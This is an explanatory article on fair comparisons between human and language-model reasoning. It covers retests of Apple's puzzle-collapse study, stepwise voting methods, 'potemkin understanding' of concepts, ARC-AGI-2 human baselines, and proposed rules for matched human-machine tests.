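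He also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and nearly all the attempts succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration, and cite the Chinese Room. Their reply is fair about recall. But if a person could explain the method and write the program, we would not conclude from a slip at move 40 of 255 that she didn't understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reported no results for people. Gary Marcus, who welcomed their paper, conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

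### What happened in the retests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer explained the failures in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position to continue from. It still began to fail at around eight discs, so length was not the whole problem, at least for this model.

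The river-crossing results showed the opposite. On solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed with little trouble. The 100-pair version is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, repeating one simple procedure over 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

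In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (March 2026) separated planning from carrying out the plan by giving models the solution method and asking for one move at a time, showing them only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes were rare and evenly spread, so voting among several attempts at each move removes most of them. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used a similar approach in 2025 to complete a 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

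Voting failed on another Apple puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right but were wrong more than half the time on a few particular ones, so adding votes didn't correct those mistakes. The difficult moves also varied from model to model. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models look eight moves ahead and combined the results, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had collapsed with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves.

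Some of this improvement came from the program that stored the positions and counted the votes, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, they show that such models could get past the 2025 collapse points with a better setup. Both OpenAI models were also running at a low reasoning setting, and companies have since released much stronger models. The Apple study remains good evidence that the models it tested could not be relied on to carry out a long procedure by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that they could not reason.

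### Defining a concept and misusing it

Models also fail in ways that length can't explain. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time but often went wrong when they had to recognise examples, write their own or edit one to fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

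Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people may be poor tests of machines. An examiner can ask a student a few questions and infer whether the student understands a concept, because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. If a model can go wrong in ways no person would, the same few correct answers are much weaker evidence that it understands. They call the resulting appearance of understanding "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

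Later studies have found similar gaps. *CORE* (2025) reports that when models failed a mathematics exercise, they could usually still describe the concept it tested. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on sets of Korean questions that need the same knowledge but make it increasingly difficult to apply. None did better on the hardest level than on the middle one. When the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge, accuracy on the hardest level ranged from 63 to 94 per cent. Explaining how the knowledge applied raised it by another 3 to 15 percentage points. The models had trouble applying what they had been told, but to such different degrees that it would be too simple to say they either understand or don't.

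According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with a human grasp of concepts. Sceptics can readily interpret the rhyme example this way.

The main difficulty is the assumption that people understand what they can recite. The physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could solve textbook problems but failed simple questions about the same ideas. Some failures by models also look more human on closer inspection. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 deliberately flawed definitions that every tested model accepted. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a flawed definition that at least one simpler model rejected. In some of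 these cases, they had filled in the missing part from what they already knew, which is also how an expert proofreader can overlook a missing word.

GPT-4o's rhyme is harder to excuse, because a person who could see that the word didn't rhyme would normally have changed it before handing in the poem. But GPT-4o had no chance to revise. Letting it revise would show whether this mattered.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell warns that tests made for people rest on assumptions that may be false of machines, which can memorise far more than people and exploit shortcuts. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) also question the use of human benchmarks in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. If a human exam is a poor guide to a machine's ability, we should interpret a failure as cautiously as a pass.

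### Which people?

"Human level" can mean different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The foundation tried the puzzles on members of the public, who averaged 60 per cent. It also reported a score of 100 per cent for a human panel, because each puzzle it kept had been solved by at least two people.

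A machine that scored 75 per cent would therefore be well above the average test-taker and well below the panel. But the panel's score doesn't mean that any one person got everything right. Imagine that ten people try each puzzle, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two succeed is

0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0017

so at least two people would solve about 998 puzzles in every 1,000, although each person solved only about 600. The foundation also left out puzzles that too few people had solved, which guarantees the panel a perfect score.

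Both figures are useful. The panel's score shows that people can solve the puzzles, so a machine's failure can't be attributed to an impossible task, as it could with Apple's river crossings. The average shows how an ordinary person would do. A comparison is unfair when one side, whether human or machine, is scored on the best of ten attempts and the other on a single attempt. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that claims about machines need rigorous measurements of people on the same task. Headlines that give only one "human" score rarely include such measurements.

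### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers first need to decide whether they are comparing services or underlying abilities. To help someone choose which service to buy, they should let the person and the machine work as they normally would, with their usual tools, and consider how serious the mistakes are as well as how many there are. To compare an underlying ability, they should match the instructions, practice, working space and number of attempts, or show that a mismatch makes no difference. In both cases they should say which people they tested and use problems that neither side has seen.

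Defenders of a machine should name the obstacle they blame for a failure before anyone removes it. If the machine still fails without the obstacle, and people succeed under the same conditions, the defenders have lost the argument about that failure. Critics should say beforehand what performance would change their minds, and a machine that then achieves it on new problems counts against them. The user who cares only about output would be wrong to ignore the label if she had no record of the particular machine's work and machines regularly made more serious mistakes than people with the same error rate.

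The Tower of Hanoi would be an easy way to compare people and models under the same conditions. Both would get the same written instructions and type out the moves for eight discs, with unlimited room for notes but no physical pegs or computer programs. In another round, both would see the current position after every move. If people also went wrong at around move 40 in the typed version, the models' mistakes at that point would no longer look especially unhuman. If people finished easily when they could see the position but the models still failed, the critics would have found a real difference between people and models.
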